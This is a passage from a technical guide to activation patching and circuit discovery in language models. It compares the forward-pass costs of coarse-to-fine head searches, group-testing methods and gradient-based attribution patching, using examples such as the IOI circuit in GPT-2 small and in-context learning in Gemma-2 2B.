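This step should cover only the selected heads. Patching the query, key, value and pattern of ten heads across all positions takes 40 passes. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.patching*, a module of ready-made sweeps, includes a function that patches these four parts and the output of every head. On GPT-2 small, that takes 720 passes across all positions, or 10,800 if each of 15 positions is patched separately. Another function patches each attention weight separately, which takes 32,400 passes for 15 positions.

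### What the search costs and which heads it never tests

A short version of the search sweeps the 24 layer outputs, opens four layers with 12 heads each, and then patches eight heads at all 15 positions. That makes 24 + 48 + 120 = 192 passes per prompt pair, compared with 2,160 for every head at every position. Suppose the four opened layers are 7 to 10, where the information moves and the name movers act. The table compares this with two variations that patch only the last five positions in the final step:

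| Search | Layer outputs | Heads | Heads by position | Total passes | Circuit heads tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open layers 7–10 | 24 | 48 | 120 | 192 | 14 of 26 |
| Open layers 7–10, last five positions | 24 | 48 | 40 | 112 | 14 of 26 |
| Test every head, last five positions | 0 | 144 | 40 | 184 | 26 of 26 |
| Every head at every position | 0 | 0 | 2,160 | 2,160 | 26 of 26 |

The first search never tests 96 of the model's 144 heads. Twelve of these are in the circuit: 0.1, 0.10, 2.2, 3.0, 4.11, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9, 11.2, 11.9 and 11.10. The first nine include every head in the circuit that detects the repeated name or helps to detect it. So an experimenter would learn that the middle heads carry something from the second subject token to the end, but not how the model recognized that "John" was a repeat. Choosing a different set of four layers wouldn't solve the problem, because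 no four layers contain more than 16 of the circuit's 26 heads.

In a model this small, the layer step saves too little to justify the risk. Testing every head and then patching eight of them separately at each of the last five positions takes 184 passes, fewer than the 192 of the original plan. The TransformerLens tutorial used 3 × 180 + 3 × 144 = 972 passes, each with a batch of eight prompts, for three sweeps over layers and positions and three over heads.

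Patching a head doesn't always reveal its role. The tutorial patched every head and still missed the backup heads as a group, since they mostly act when the name movers are disabled. It also missed heads 2.2 and 4.11, which act at the word after the first "John". That word comes before the two prompts differ, so patching these heads there has no effect. Even the full sweep of 2,160 passes would miss that role with these prompts. Wang and colleagues found the two heads by replacing all the names with random ones.

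The search saves more passes in bigger models. In GPT-2 XL, patching the 96 layer outputs and then each head in eight layers takes 296 passes, compared with 1,200 for patching every head. In Chinchilla, patching 160 outputs and then each head in ten layers takes 800 passes instead of 5,120, but patching just ten heads separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt would then take another 10,240. With long prompts, narrowing down the positions saves more passes than narrowing down the layers.

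### When to stop

The experimenter can stop refining the search once it has answered their question. The first sweep is enough to show when the model moves the name information to the last token, but explaining how it does so requires continuing down to the heads and their parts.

It is harder to know when the list of heads is long enough. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest aiming for a set that restores, say, 90% of the model's performance, because the last few percent may require many minor units. They also recommend confirming the set separately by corrupting everything outside it, on prompts that vary more widely than those in the search, and checking that the behavior remains.

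The IOI circuit shows why a recovery target alone isn't enough. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the task is 3.56. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside their 26-head circuit with averages, the logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13%. With a simpler 13-head circuit, which left out the backup heads and the two negative heads that work against the right answer, it changed by only 0.1, or 3%. A search with a 90% target could have stopped at 13 heads and rejected the more complete circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that omitting negative heads can hide the absence of positive ones, and they consider this an unsolved problem.

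A further test is to disable the strongest group of heads and repeat the sweep. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again and found the eight backup heads. This second sweep takes at most 144 passes and is worth running whenever the behavior persists after heads that seemed essential are disabled. It doesn't prove that the list is complete. Wang and colleagues later found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference.

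### Positions first in Gemma-2 2B

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) examined how Google's Gemma-2 2B infers a task from examples in its prompt. The study identified which positions mattered before turning to the heads. A typical few-shot prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with a new country. The study covered five such tasks, mainly with three or ten examples per prompt.

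Bakalova and colleagues used the connection between two positions, across all layers and heads at once, as the unit of intervention. To cut the connection from position A to position B, they replaced A's keys and values with those from a prompt of random words, but only when B attended to A. They treated each input or output as one position, however many tokens it had. With ten examples, that gives 42 positions and 861 possible connections. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers of eight heads, so separating the connections by head would give 179,088.

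They didn't sweep the 861 connections one by one. Earlier work suggested a simple circuit, in which each example's output reads from its own input and the last position then reads from all the outputs and the new input. They kept only these connections, cut the others and measured how often the model still answered correctly. Where accuracy fell, they added back whole types of connection, such as those from earlier outputs to later ones. They chose the simplest circuit that reached an accuracy of about 0.9 with three examples, or the most accurate one if none did. With ten examples, the accuracies were:

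| Task | Full model | Simple circuit | Chosen circuit | Connections added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | Between neighboring examples |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 | Between neighboring examples |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | None |
| Capitalization | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 | From each output to all later outputs |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 | Between neighboring examples |

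The chosen circuits recovered at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on every task. Bakalova and colleagues had selected them on the 2B version of Gemma-2, but they also reached this level in the 9B and 27B versions. The match was weaker at prompt lengths the researchers had not used for the selection. With five examples, the country-capital circuit scored 0.66, compared with 0.85 for the full model.

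They looked for heads only after this, using gradients instead of exact patches. They started from the chosen connections, removed the lowest-scoring 20% of heads, recalculated the scores and repeated. They stopped when the loss had more than doubled or accuracy had dropped by more than 10%, and then removed individual edges under slightly different limits. They chose these limits in preliminary experiments without much tuning. Information moved between examples mostly in the lower half of the network, while the middle and upper layers gathered it at the last position.

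Bakalova and colleagues say they could have started with individual edges. They chose positions first more to help interpretation than to save compute, because they expected the resulting circuit to have a more regular structure, which would let them interpret all the edges between two positions together.

Compute still limited the test sets to 100 prompts. One patching run took about 40 minutes on an A100 GPU for a task with three examples and about four hours with ten, and the larger models took longer. With 100 prompts, an accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.87 on the person-sport task is weak evidence that the added connections matter. The drops on the capital and capitalization tasks are far too large to be sampling error.

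A harder version of the past-tense task showed that a coarse result may not carry over to new prompts. In seven of the ten examples, Bakalova and colleagues used verbs such as "put", whose past tense is the same as the present, so these examples also fit a copying task. The full model still scored 95%, but the simple circuit fell to 56%, and adding the connections between neighboring examples raised it only to 68%. The separators between words had seemed unimportant on the original tasks, but here a circuit needed connections through them to reach 89.9%. An experimenter who changes the prompts should therefore repeat the coarse sweep before treating any position as unimportant.

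### When to change the order

A small model with a short prompt may not need a coarse-to-fine search. The two-layer model in the beginner's tutorial had few enough heads to patch every one at every position. In GPT-2 small, it makes sense to skip the layer sweep and start with the 144 heads, unless the experiment needs many prompt pairs.

A good hypothesis about positions can replace the first sweep. Wang and colleagues patched edges from the first step of their search, working backward from the output. They first found the name movers, the heads at the last token that affected the logits directly. Next they looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries, then for heads at the second subject token that affected the values of those heads. Finally, they looked at the token after the subject's first mention for heads that affected the induction heads' keys. Each stage showed them which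 position to examine next.

This search didn't take less compute than a descent. Each patched edge takes two passes once the original activations have been saved, and the four stages test at most 144, 120, 96 and 72 heads, since only earlier heads can affect later ones. The total is up to 864 passes per prompt pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs. But they learned which heads affect which, and found heads that couldn't be found with the tutorial's prompts.

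An experimenter can find the last stage of a circuit without patching. The final residual stream is a sum of contributions, so one ordinary run shows how much each head directly adds to the difference between the correct and incorrect names' logits. The TransformerLens tutorial calculated this before patching anything and found that heads 9.6 and 9.9 increased the difference most, while 10.7 and 11.10 reduced it most. The calculation misses heads that act only through later heads, such as those that detect the repeated name, so it can guide the search but can't replace patching.

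## Testing units in groups to save forward passes

A single forward pass can overwrite any number of units at once, even units from different layers or heads. If patching 64 neurons together changes nothing, an experimenter might dismiss all 64 after one pass. Kramár and colleagues tested three methods based on this idea, called Blocks, Hierarchical and Subsampling. All three found the units with the largest effects in fewer passes than patching units one at a time in random order, but gradient estimates did even better.

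### Blocks

Blocks tests fixed groups and then searches inside the strongest ones:

1. Shuffle the units and divide them into blocks of equal size.
2. Patch each block as a whole and record the absolute size of its effect.
3. Open the block with the largest effect and patch its units one at a time.
4. Continue with the next strongest block until the budget of passes runs out.

Suppose there are $N$ units, of which $k$ are important, and each block holds $B$ units. Testing the blocks takes $N/B$ passes, and opening one takes $B$. If the important units are all in different blocks and the search opens only those blocks, then

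$$\text{cost}(B) = \frac{N}{B} + kB$$

Smaller blocks mean more blocks to test, but larger blocks contain more irrelevant units that the experimenter has to patch individually. The total number of forward passes, $N/B + kB$, has derivative $-N/B^2 + k$, which is zero at $B = \sqrt{N/k}$. This block size gives the minimum of $2\sqrt{Nk}$ passes.

If nine of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons matter, the best block size is $\sqrt{36{,}864/9} = 64$. Testing the 576 blocks takes 576 passes, and testing each neuron in nine of them takes another 576. The total is 1,152 passes, 1/32 of the number needed to test every neuron individually.

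An experimenter won't know $k$ in advance, but a moderately wrong guess does little harm. Blocks of 32 or 128 neurons would raise the number of passes by 25%, to 1,440, and blocks of 16 or 256 would roughly double it. The number of passes also grows more slowly than the number of units. Treating each neuron at the last five positions as a separate unit gives five times as many units, but Blocks needs only about 2.2 times as many passes if nine still matter.

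### Groups within groups

Hierarchical repeatedly combines small blocks into larger ones. It keeps the groups waiting to be tested in a priority queue, with the most promising first. At each step, the algorithm patches the first group in the queue. If the group contains a single unit, the algorithm records its effect. Otherwise, it splits the group and adds the parts to the queue, using the effect of the whole group as their priority.

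A part never gets a higher priority than the group it came from. Kramár and colleagues added this limit because they patched several groups in each batch, and without it some groups could go untested for a long time.

The search splits each group into three. If only one unit out of $N$ matters, splitting into $b$ parts finds it in about $b \log_b N$ forward passes, and the whole number that minimizes this is $b = 3$. Splitting into two or four takes only about 6% more passes.

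Halving makes the count easy to follow. Start with nine blocks of 4,096 neurons, each containing one important neuron. Testing the blocks takes nine passes. Isolating one neuron among 4,096 takes 12 halvings, and testing both halves each time makes 24 passes:

$$9 + 9 \times 12 \times 2 = 225$$

That is about a fifth of what Blocks needs. A random shuffle will almost never put exactly one important neuron in each block. If the tests are accurate, though, other arrangements take at most 225 passes, because important neurons in the same block share the early tests.

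The drawback is that the first tests must detect one neuron's effect among thousands of others. Suppose the unimportant neurons have independent random effects with standard deviation $s$. Their total varies by about $8s$ in a block of 64 and by about $64s$ in a block of 4,096. A neuron with an effect of $30s$ would stand out in the smaller block, but the search could easily miss it in the larger one.

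### Random subsets

Subsampling draws a new random set for every pass. Each unit joins the set with probability $p$, independently of the others. After many passes, the estimated effect of unit $n$ is the average effect of the sets that contained it minus the average effect of the sets that didn't:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \frac{1}{m_+}\sum_{S \ni n} I(S) \;-\; \frac{1}{m_-}\sum_{S \not\ni n} I(S)$$

Here $I(S)$ is the effect of patching the set $S$, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the numbers of sets with and without $n$. Every other unit is as likely to appear in a set with $n$ as in a set without it, so its own effect cancels out on average. The experimenter then patches the units with the largest estimates one at a time to measure their effects exactly.

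Interactions don't cancel out in the same way. Suppose the effect of a set is the sum of its units' effects plus a constant $\sigma_{nn'}$ for each pair of units in it. Kramár and colleagues show that the average estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{I}(n)\big] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

The interaction between $n$ and $n'$ appears only in sets that contain $n$, and a fraction $p$ of those also contain $n'$. If a unit has an effect of 0.10 and its interactions add up to −2, the average estimate is 0.08 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.04 at $p = 0.03$. At $p = 0.5$ it is −0.90, which has the wrong sign and nine times the magnitude of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues used only $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.03$ after finding that larger values consistently did worse.

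A small $p$ makes the estimates noisier. With $p = 0.01$, 1,152 passes would test each neuron in GPT-2 small only about 12 times, each time together with about 369 others. Running more passes reduces this noise but does not change the bias.

### One prompt pair or many

Subsampling can draw a new prompt pair for every set, so the same passes average over both prompts and units. Blocks and Hierarchical have to repeat their tests on every pair, so the Blocks search that took 1,152 passes would take 115,200 on 100 pairs. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend Subsampling for many pairs and Blocks for a single pair, where its results are easier to understand because each is the measured effect of a known set. Subsampling can still miss a unit that raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others, because those effects cancel in the average.

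They also suggest using these methods to patch layers separately at each position of a long prompt. Chinchilla has 80 attention and 80 MLP outputs, so a 1,024-token prompt has 163,840 combinations of output and position. If nine of these combinations mattered, Blocks would need about 2,430 passes. The methods work less well on the residual stream, because when a set contains the stream at the same position in two layers, the later patch overwrites most of what the earlier one changed.

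### When group effects mislead

All three methods assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its units' effects. Even when this holds, the strongest group may not contain the strongest unit. The following invented example has four blocks of four units:

| Block | Effects of its units alone | Effect of the block | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | Opened third; contains a strong unit |
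| B | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.60 | Opened second; contains only weak units |
| C | 0.50, −0.45, 0, 0 | 0.05 | Opened last; contains two strong units |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | Opened first; no unit has an effect alone |

In blocks A, B and C, the effects of the individual units add up exactly to the effect of the block. Block B ranks above A because it has many weak effects, and C ranks last because two strong effects have opposite signs. With a budget of 12 passes after the block tests, the search would never test the parts of C separately.

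In block D, either of two units can do the same job, so the behavior suffers only when both are patched. The search looks inside this block first but finds no single unit that has an effect on its own. If the shuffle had put the two units in different blocks, neither block would have shown an effect.

Once a block is open, the experimenter can compare its total effect with the effects of its individual units without another pass. In block D, the gap of 0.80 would reveal the interaction. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) gives evidence that joint patches reveal such effects better in real models. In its tests on pairs of sites in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the predicted interaction showed up more than ten times as strongly, by mean square, when both sites were patched together in 171 of 185 runs.

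Interactions between units can make a group look less important than a smaller group inside it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, which is less than patching the circuit alone and well below the 6.19 expected if the two effects added up. The other heads helped the model while the circuit was intact, but pushed it toward the wrong name once the circuit was patched.

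Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that a group's effect equals the sum of its units' effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more units. The number of these terms doubles with each added unit, which is a reason to keep groups small. Closely matched prompts should also help, because the interaction between a unit and the rest of the model tends to shrink as the two runs' activations become more alike.

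### Random groups and natural ones

Kramár and colleagues shuffle the units before grouping them, but an experimenter could also use natural groups, such as the heads of each layer. Natural groups require fewer passes when the important units are concentrated in a few of them. The three name movers in GPT-2 small are in layers 9 and 10, so testing all 12 layers and then each of the 12 heads in those two layers takes 36 passes. Random groups of 12 would usually put the three heads in three different groups, and the search would then take 48 passes.

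Heads in the same layer also can't feed into each other, but in a group that spans several layers, patching an early head may already have most of the effect that patching a later head would have. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired an IOI head that steers the name movers with an earlier head that helps detect the repeated name. In all 36 pairs they tested, each head had a smaller effect when the other was already patched.

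The main advantage of random groups is that the experimenter can reshuffle and retest them. Two particular neurons have a 0.17% chance of landing in the same block of 64, so if their effects cancel in one shuffle, they will almost certainly be apart in the next. Natural groups keep the same units together in every test. Layer 10, for example, always includes both head 10.0, which raises the score of the right name, and head 10.7, which lowers it.

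*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) warns that a coarse search over natural groups can permanently exclude a circuit whose parts are spread across many groups. The paper's search tool, made for simulated nervous systems, includes a control that shuffles the group labels. If the shuffled groups work as well as the natural ones, the labels did not help the search.

### Fitting all the effects together

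Subsampling estimates each unit separately and treats the other units in the set as noise. A regression can instead fit all the effects at once, so it attributes a large drop to the one head that all the damaging sets share. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) introduced COAR, which fits a linear regression to the results of disabling random sets of components.

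Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* to find attention heads that a model needs for tasks such as math and coding. They zeroed the outputs of random groups of heads instead of patching in values from another prompt. They then fitted the changes in accuracy with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero.

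Compressed sensing theory explains how 100 measurements can give information about 1,024 heads. If only $k$ of $N$ units matter and their effects add, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$. For nine neurons among 36,864, that expression is about 75, although the true number also depends on an unknown constant and on noise.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues disabled 2% of the heads at a time and measured accuracy on 100 math problems. They then disabled the top five heads and tested the model on the full dataset:

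| How the heads were chosen | Evaluations | Drop in math accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets | 100 | 40.6 |
| Random sets | 300 | 52.4 |
| Each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Each head again after every choice | 5,120 | 55.4 |

The random-set results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 3.9 points. Bair and colleagues balanced the sets so that each head was disabled about equally often. With purely random sets, the 100-evaluation version would have left about 136 of the 1,024 heads untested.

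The method was much worse at recovering a longer list of top heads. With 300 evaluations, it found on average two-thirds of the two heads that ranked highest when tested individually, but only 27% of the top ten. Two heads accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, so the method could do well on this task without ranking the others correctly. The method is therefore better suited to finding a few dominant heads than to mapping a circuit like the one for IOI.

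The saving also depends on knowing good settings in advance. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 sets with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads disabled. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses a similar regression on 200 random sets to rank 1,152 heads, and describes the assumption of additive effects as a ranking heuristic. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It fits decision trees to the results and extracts interactions as well as single effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method could remove more attention heads than an additive Lasso could.

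In Bair and colleagues' comparison on math, their additive method caused a drop of 41.1 points with 300 evaluations, and ProxySPEX caused a drop of 41.9 points with 500. The additive method searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched only 96. But Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 evaluations for a ProxySPEX search of that size, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ProxySPEX performs with its usual number of evaluations.

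### Searches that adapt as they go

An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next group to test. Mahdavi and colleagues tried this on a simulated fly nervous system with 4,604 neurons, where other researchers had already found a set of 148 that could produce a walking rhythm. The search had to keep 145 of those 148 (the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons), so the task was to find three more among the remaining 4,459.

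The search removes a large group and checks whether the rhythm persists. If it doesn't, the search splits the group and tests each part. In five of seven runs it narrowed the set to 148 neurons, using 66 to 97 evaluations, and in three it recovered exactly the published set.

Two groups that are each safe to remove may not be safe to remove together, so the search retests them as a pair. If that test fails, it removes them one at a time instead. The search never needed this fallback in small artificial systems with additive effects, but it did in 73% of the retests in systems where either of two units was enough. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore don't claim that the number of tests always grows logarithmically with the number of neurons.

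Finding backup units takes a different kind of adaptation, like the second sweep that Wang and colleagues ran with the name movers disabled. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks units by how much their effects grow after a first set is disabled, and it recovered the same backup heads on IOI. In the invented example above, disabling one of the two interchangeable units in block D would raise the other's effect from 0 to 0.80.

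A search can also learn which groups to test. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives each head a trainable score, draws sets that favor high-scoring heads, and uses gradients to adjust the scores after each test. The sets start large, to detect effects that need several heads, and then shrink to distinguish the heads within a good set. On GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this schedule worked better than training on single heads throughout.

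With one fixed configuration per model, the method ranked heads about as well as patching each head exactly. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of heads, so the method saves time only in larger models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching, but on the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower.

Learning a search strategy that carries over to new behaviors takes far more forward passes. *MechRL* (2026) reports about 600,000 passes to train one, while testing edges individually took between several thousand and nearly 20,000 passes per behavior. Even at 20,000 passes per behavior, the strategy would have to be used on 30 behaviors to save as many passes as its training took. Edge-by-edge search also found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten behaviors tested.

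## Estimating every effect at once from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all units from two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are. The experimenter calculates how steeply the score changes with each activation and multiplies that slope by the change a patch would make to the activation, without overwriting anything. Researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune, and Nanda applied the idea to patching between two prompts.

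### From a patch to a slope

Take a noising experiment. Let $a_u$ be the activation of unit $u$ on the clean prompt, $a'_u$ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and $f_u(a)$ the score of the clean run when the unit is set to $a$. Exact patching measures

$$e(u) = f_u(a'_u) - f_u(a_u)$$

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. Writing $y$ for the score, this gives

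$$f_u(a'_u) \approx f_u(a_u) + (a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_u} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{e}(u) = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_u}$$

Suppose a unit consists of two numbers. The patch would change the first by 0.5 and the second by −1, and the gradient of the score is 2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The estimated effect of the patch is then 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7.

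The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run a backward pass from the clean score and save the gradient at every activation.
4. For each unit, multiply the difference in activations by the gradient and add up the entries.

The third step makes the method fast. Backpropagation works back from the output layer by layer, computing the slope of the score with respect to every activation. These slopes include a unit's effects through later layers. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and the multiplications in the last step take almost none, so together with the two forward passes, the method takes about as much compute as four forward passes. To estimate the results of a denoising experiment, the experimenter runs the backward pass on the corrupted prompt and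 reverses the sign of the difference.

Like exact patching, the method misses the role of heads 2.2 and 4.11 on the John and Mary prompts, because their activations are the same in the clean and corrupted runs.

### Adding estimates up within a layer

An attention layer's output $o$ is the sum of its heads' outputs $h_k$. All the heads write to the same place, so the score has the same gradient $g$ with respect to each of them as it has with respect to the sum. The estimate for the layer is therefore the sum of the estimates for its heads:

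$$\hat{e}(\text{layer}) = (o' - o)\cdot g = \sum_k (h'_k - h_k)\cdot g = \sum_k \hat{e}(\text{head } k)$$

The same holds for the neurons of an MLP layer and for the positions of a single head. An experimenter can calculate the estimates at the finest level first and add them to get the coarser ones. For GPT-2 small and a 15-token prompt, there are 2,160 estimates, one for each head at each position. Adding over positions gives 144 estimates for whole heads, and adding those over the heads in each layer gives 12 estimates for the attention layers.

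With gradients, small units need no more passes than large ones, so the search can start with small units instead of first ruling out whole layers. The hand search tested heads only in layers 7 to 10, so it never tested 12 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. Attribution patching estimates the effect of all 144 heads.

Memory becomes the main limit at the finest level. Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt take up 5.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the method needs the clean activations, the corrupted activations and the gradients. Processing the gradients layer by layer during the backward pass can reduce memory use.

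The sums work only with signed estimates, so opposite effects inside a large unit can cancel. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each prompt pair before averaging, because many units raise the score on some pairs and lower it on others. These averages are useful for ranking units, but they no longer add up to the average for the layer. The safest approach is to save the signed estimate for every pair and decide later how to combine them.

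Estimates from different layers don't add up to the effect of patching those layers together. Suppose a head in layer 7 affects the output only by changing a head in layer 8. If patching either one lowers the score by 1, patching both also lowers it by 1, but the two estimates add up to 2.

### Where a straight line is a good approximation

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. They matched well for head outputs, both for whole heads and at single positions, and for queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They also matched well for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP layer. They were poor for that layer and for the residual stream, although the residual stream estimates still showed roughly where the information moved.

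A linear approximation is most accurate for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream at a position is a large change. Layer normalization makes the problem worse. It rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before each layer's computation and again before the model computes the logits. Changing only the vector's length therefore has no effect, and the gradient along the vector is zero.

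A toy model with two entries in its stream shows the consequence. The model rescales the vector to length 1, then computes its score as the first entry minus the second. The clean stream is (1, 0), with a score of 1, and the corrupted stream is (0, 1), with a score of −1. Patching the corrupted stream into the clean run changes the score by −2. The patch lowers the first entry by 1 and raises the second by 1, but the first change lies along the clean vector, and the gradient in that direction is zero. The estimate includes only the second change, so it predicts −1, half the true effect.

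Nanda expected the method to be almost perfect for the residual stream near the last layer, where little computation remains, but found that layer normalization prevented this. Most smaller units don't have this problem. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the change from patching one head is usually nearly orthogonal to the rest of the stream, so the normalization's rescaling acts almost like multiplication by a constant.

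One remedy is to treat the length of the clean vector as fixed during the backward pass. In the toy model this gives exactly −2. Kramár and colleagues analyzed the geometry and found that it helps when the two vectors have the same length or, with rare exceptions, when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees. It mostly makes the estimate worse when the vectors are close together, so it is a sensible choice for the residual stream but a poor one for heads and neurons. Kramár and colleagues did not test it on a language model.

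The first MLP layer is a special case because it may act as an extension of the token embedding, in which case its output depends mainly on which of about 50,000 tokens is present. There is no reason to expect points on the line between its outputs for "John" and "Mary" to be meaningful inputs to later layers, so the gradient at one end is a poor guide to the effect of moving to the other.

Nanda expects the method to work best near the end of a circuit and for heads that move information between positions, and to work badly where many MLP layers build on each other's results. He calls these guesses based on limited evidence. The method also can't detect an effect that depends on two features changing together, but neither can exact patching of a single small unit.

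Some errors in the gradient estimate help a search by pointing to heads worth investigating. For example, backup heads adjust their attention when a name mover is disabled. Their response is so nonlinear that its effects cancel over the full patch, but not at the start, where the gradient is taken. The gradient can therefore give a backup head a large score when exact patching gives it a small one.

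### Saturated attention weights

An exact patch reveals false positives with only a few extra passes. Attention produces many false negatives, which are more serious because the experimenter has no reason to patch those units.

When only one match score changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Here $z$ is the match score of one position relative to all the others. Suppose $z$ is 6 on the clean prompt, and patching the query lowers it to −1:

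| | Clean | Patched | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative match score $z$ | 6 | −1 | |
| True attention weight | 0.998 | 0.269 | −0.73 |
| Weight predicted from the clean gradient | 0.998 | 0.980 | −0.017 |

The slope of the sigmoid at 6 is 0.998 × 0.002, or about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of −7 gives −0.017. This is 42 times too small. If the score rises by 2 for each unit of attention weight, patching this query lowers it by 1.46, while attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.03. A search with a threshold of 0.05 would reject the query. The weight is saturated at the clean end, so close to its maximum that small changes in $z$ hardly affect it.

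Starting from the other end overestimates the change. The slope at $z = -1$ is 0.197, which predicts a rise of 1.38 when $z$ goes up to 6. That is almost twice the true rise and more than the maximum possible change of 1 in an attention weight, but it wouldn't cause a false negative. An experimenter could therefore run a second backward pass on the corrupted prompt and look at units that rank high in either direction. However, the two directions measure different effects. Kramár and colleagues found that their improved method did noticeably worse at denoising than at noising on IOI, and they could not explain why.

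Their own remedy is to calculate the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query whose attention weights form the vector $A$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{e}(q) = (A_{\text{patched}} - A)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial A}$$

In the example, this gives −0.73 × 2 = −1.46, the right answer. To correct all the queries, the experimenter combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much compute as the model's ordinary attention calculation.

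Keys are harder to correct because every later position can read from them. Recalculating all the weights for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one match score multiplies all the other weights by the same factor, so a short formula gives the new weights and reduces the total time to the square of the length, as in ordinary attention. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among the parts of attention heads.

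Neurons can also saturate, but the solution is simpler. The experimenter can apply the approximation to the neuron's output, after the nonlinear function, instead of its input. An exact patch has the same effect at either point, but using the output avoids approximating that function linearly.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A unit can affect the score through several paths. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly, but also changes a later layer in a way that lowers it by 0.95. The true effect is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, which is one twentieth of the true effect.

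Kramár and colleagues address this with a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer's output. With $\hat{e}_\ell(u)$ for the estimate when layer $\ell$ is blocked, the final score is

$$\hat{c}(u) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{e}_\ell(u)\right|$$

If the neuron is in a 12-layer model and its indirect path runs through a single later layer, blocking that layer leaves only the direct path and gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.0025. The final score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.0025) / 11 = 0.093. That is nearly twice the true effect, but the neuron now ranks high enough to be tested with an exact patch, which corrects the estimate.

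GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half that if the experimenter reuses intermediate results. Without this reuse, the extra passes for Chinchilla's 80 layers take as much compute as 160 forward passes per prompt pair. That is far more than the four passes of plain attribution patching, but negligible compared with 2.7 billion exact patches.

The evidence that cancellation causes these false negatives is reasonable but thin. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranking GradDrop improved most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which implies strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. They also found that GradDrop helps less when they average over many prompt pairs, because a near-exact cancellation on one pair is unlikely to recur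 on another.

### How well the estimates rank small units

Kramár and colleagues compared search methods by counting the passes each one needed to find and exactly patch the units with the largest true effects. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The units were neurons in some experiments and the parts of attention heads in others. Attribution patching beat all the group-testing methods. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated passages of text, so its success did not depend on carefully matched prompts.

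These experiments tested whether the largest effects ranked near the top, not whether their estimated sizes were accurate. An experimenter should therefore use the estimates to decide what to patch, and report the effects measured by patching.

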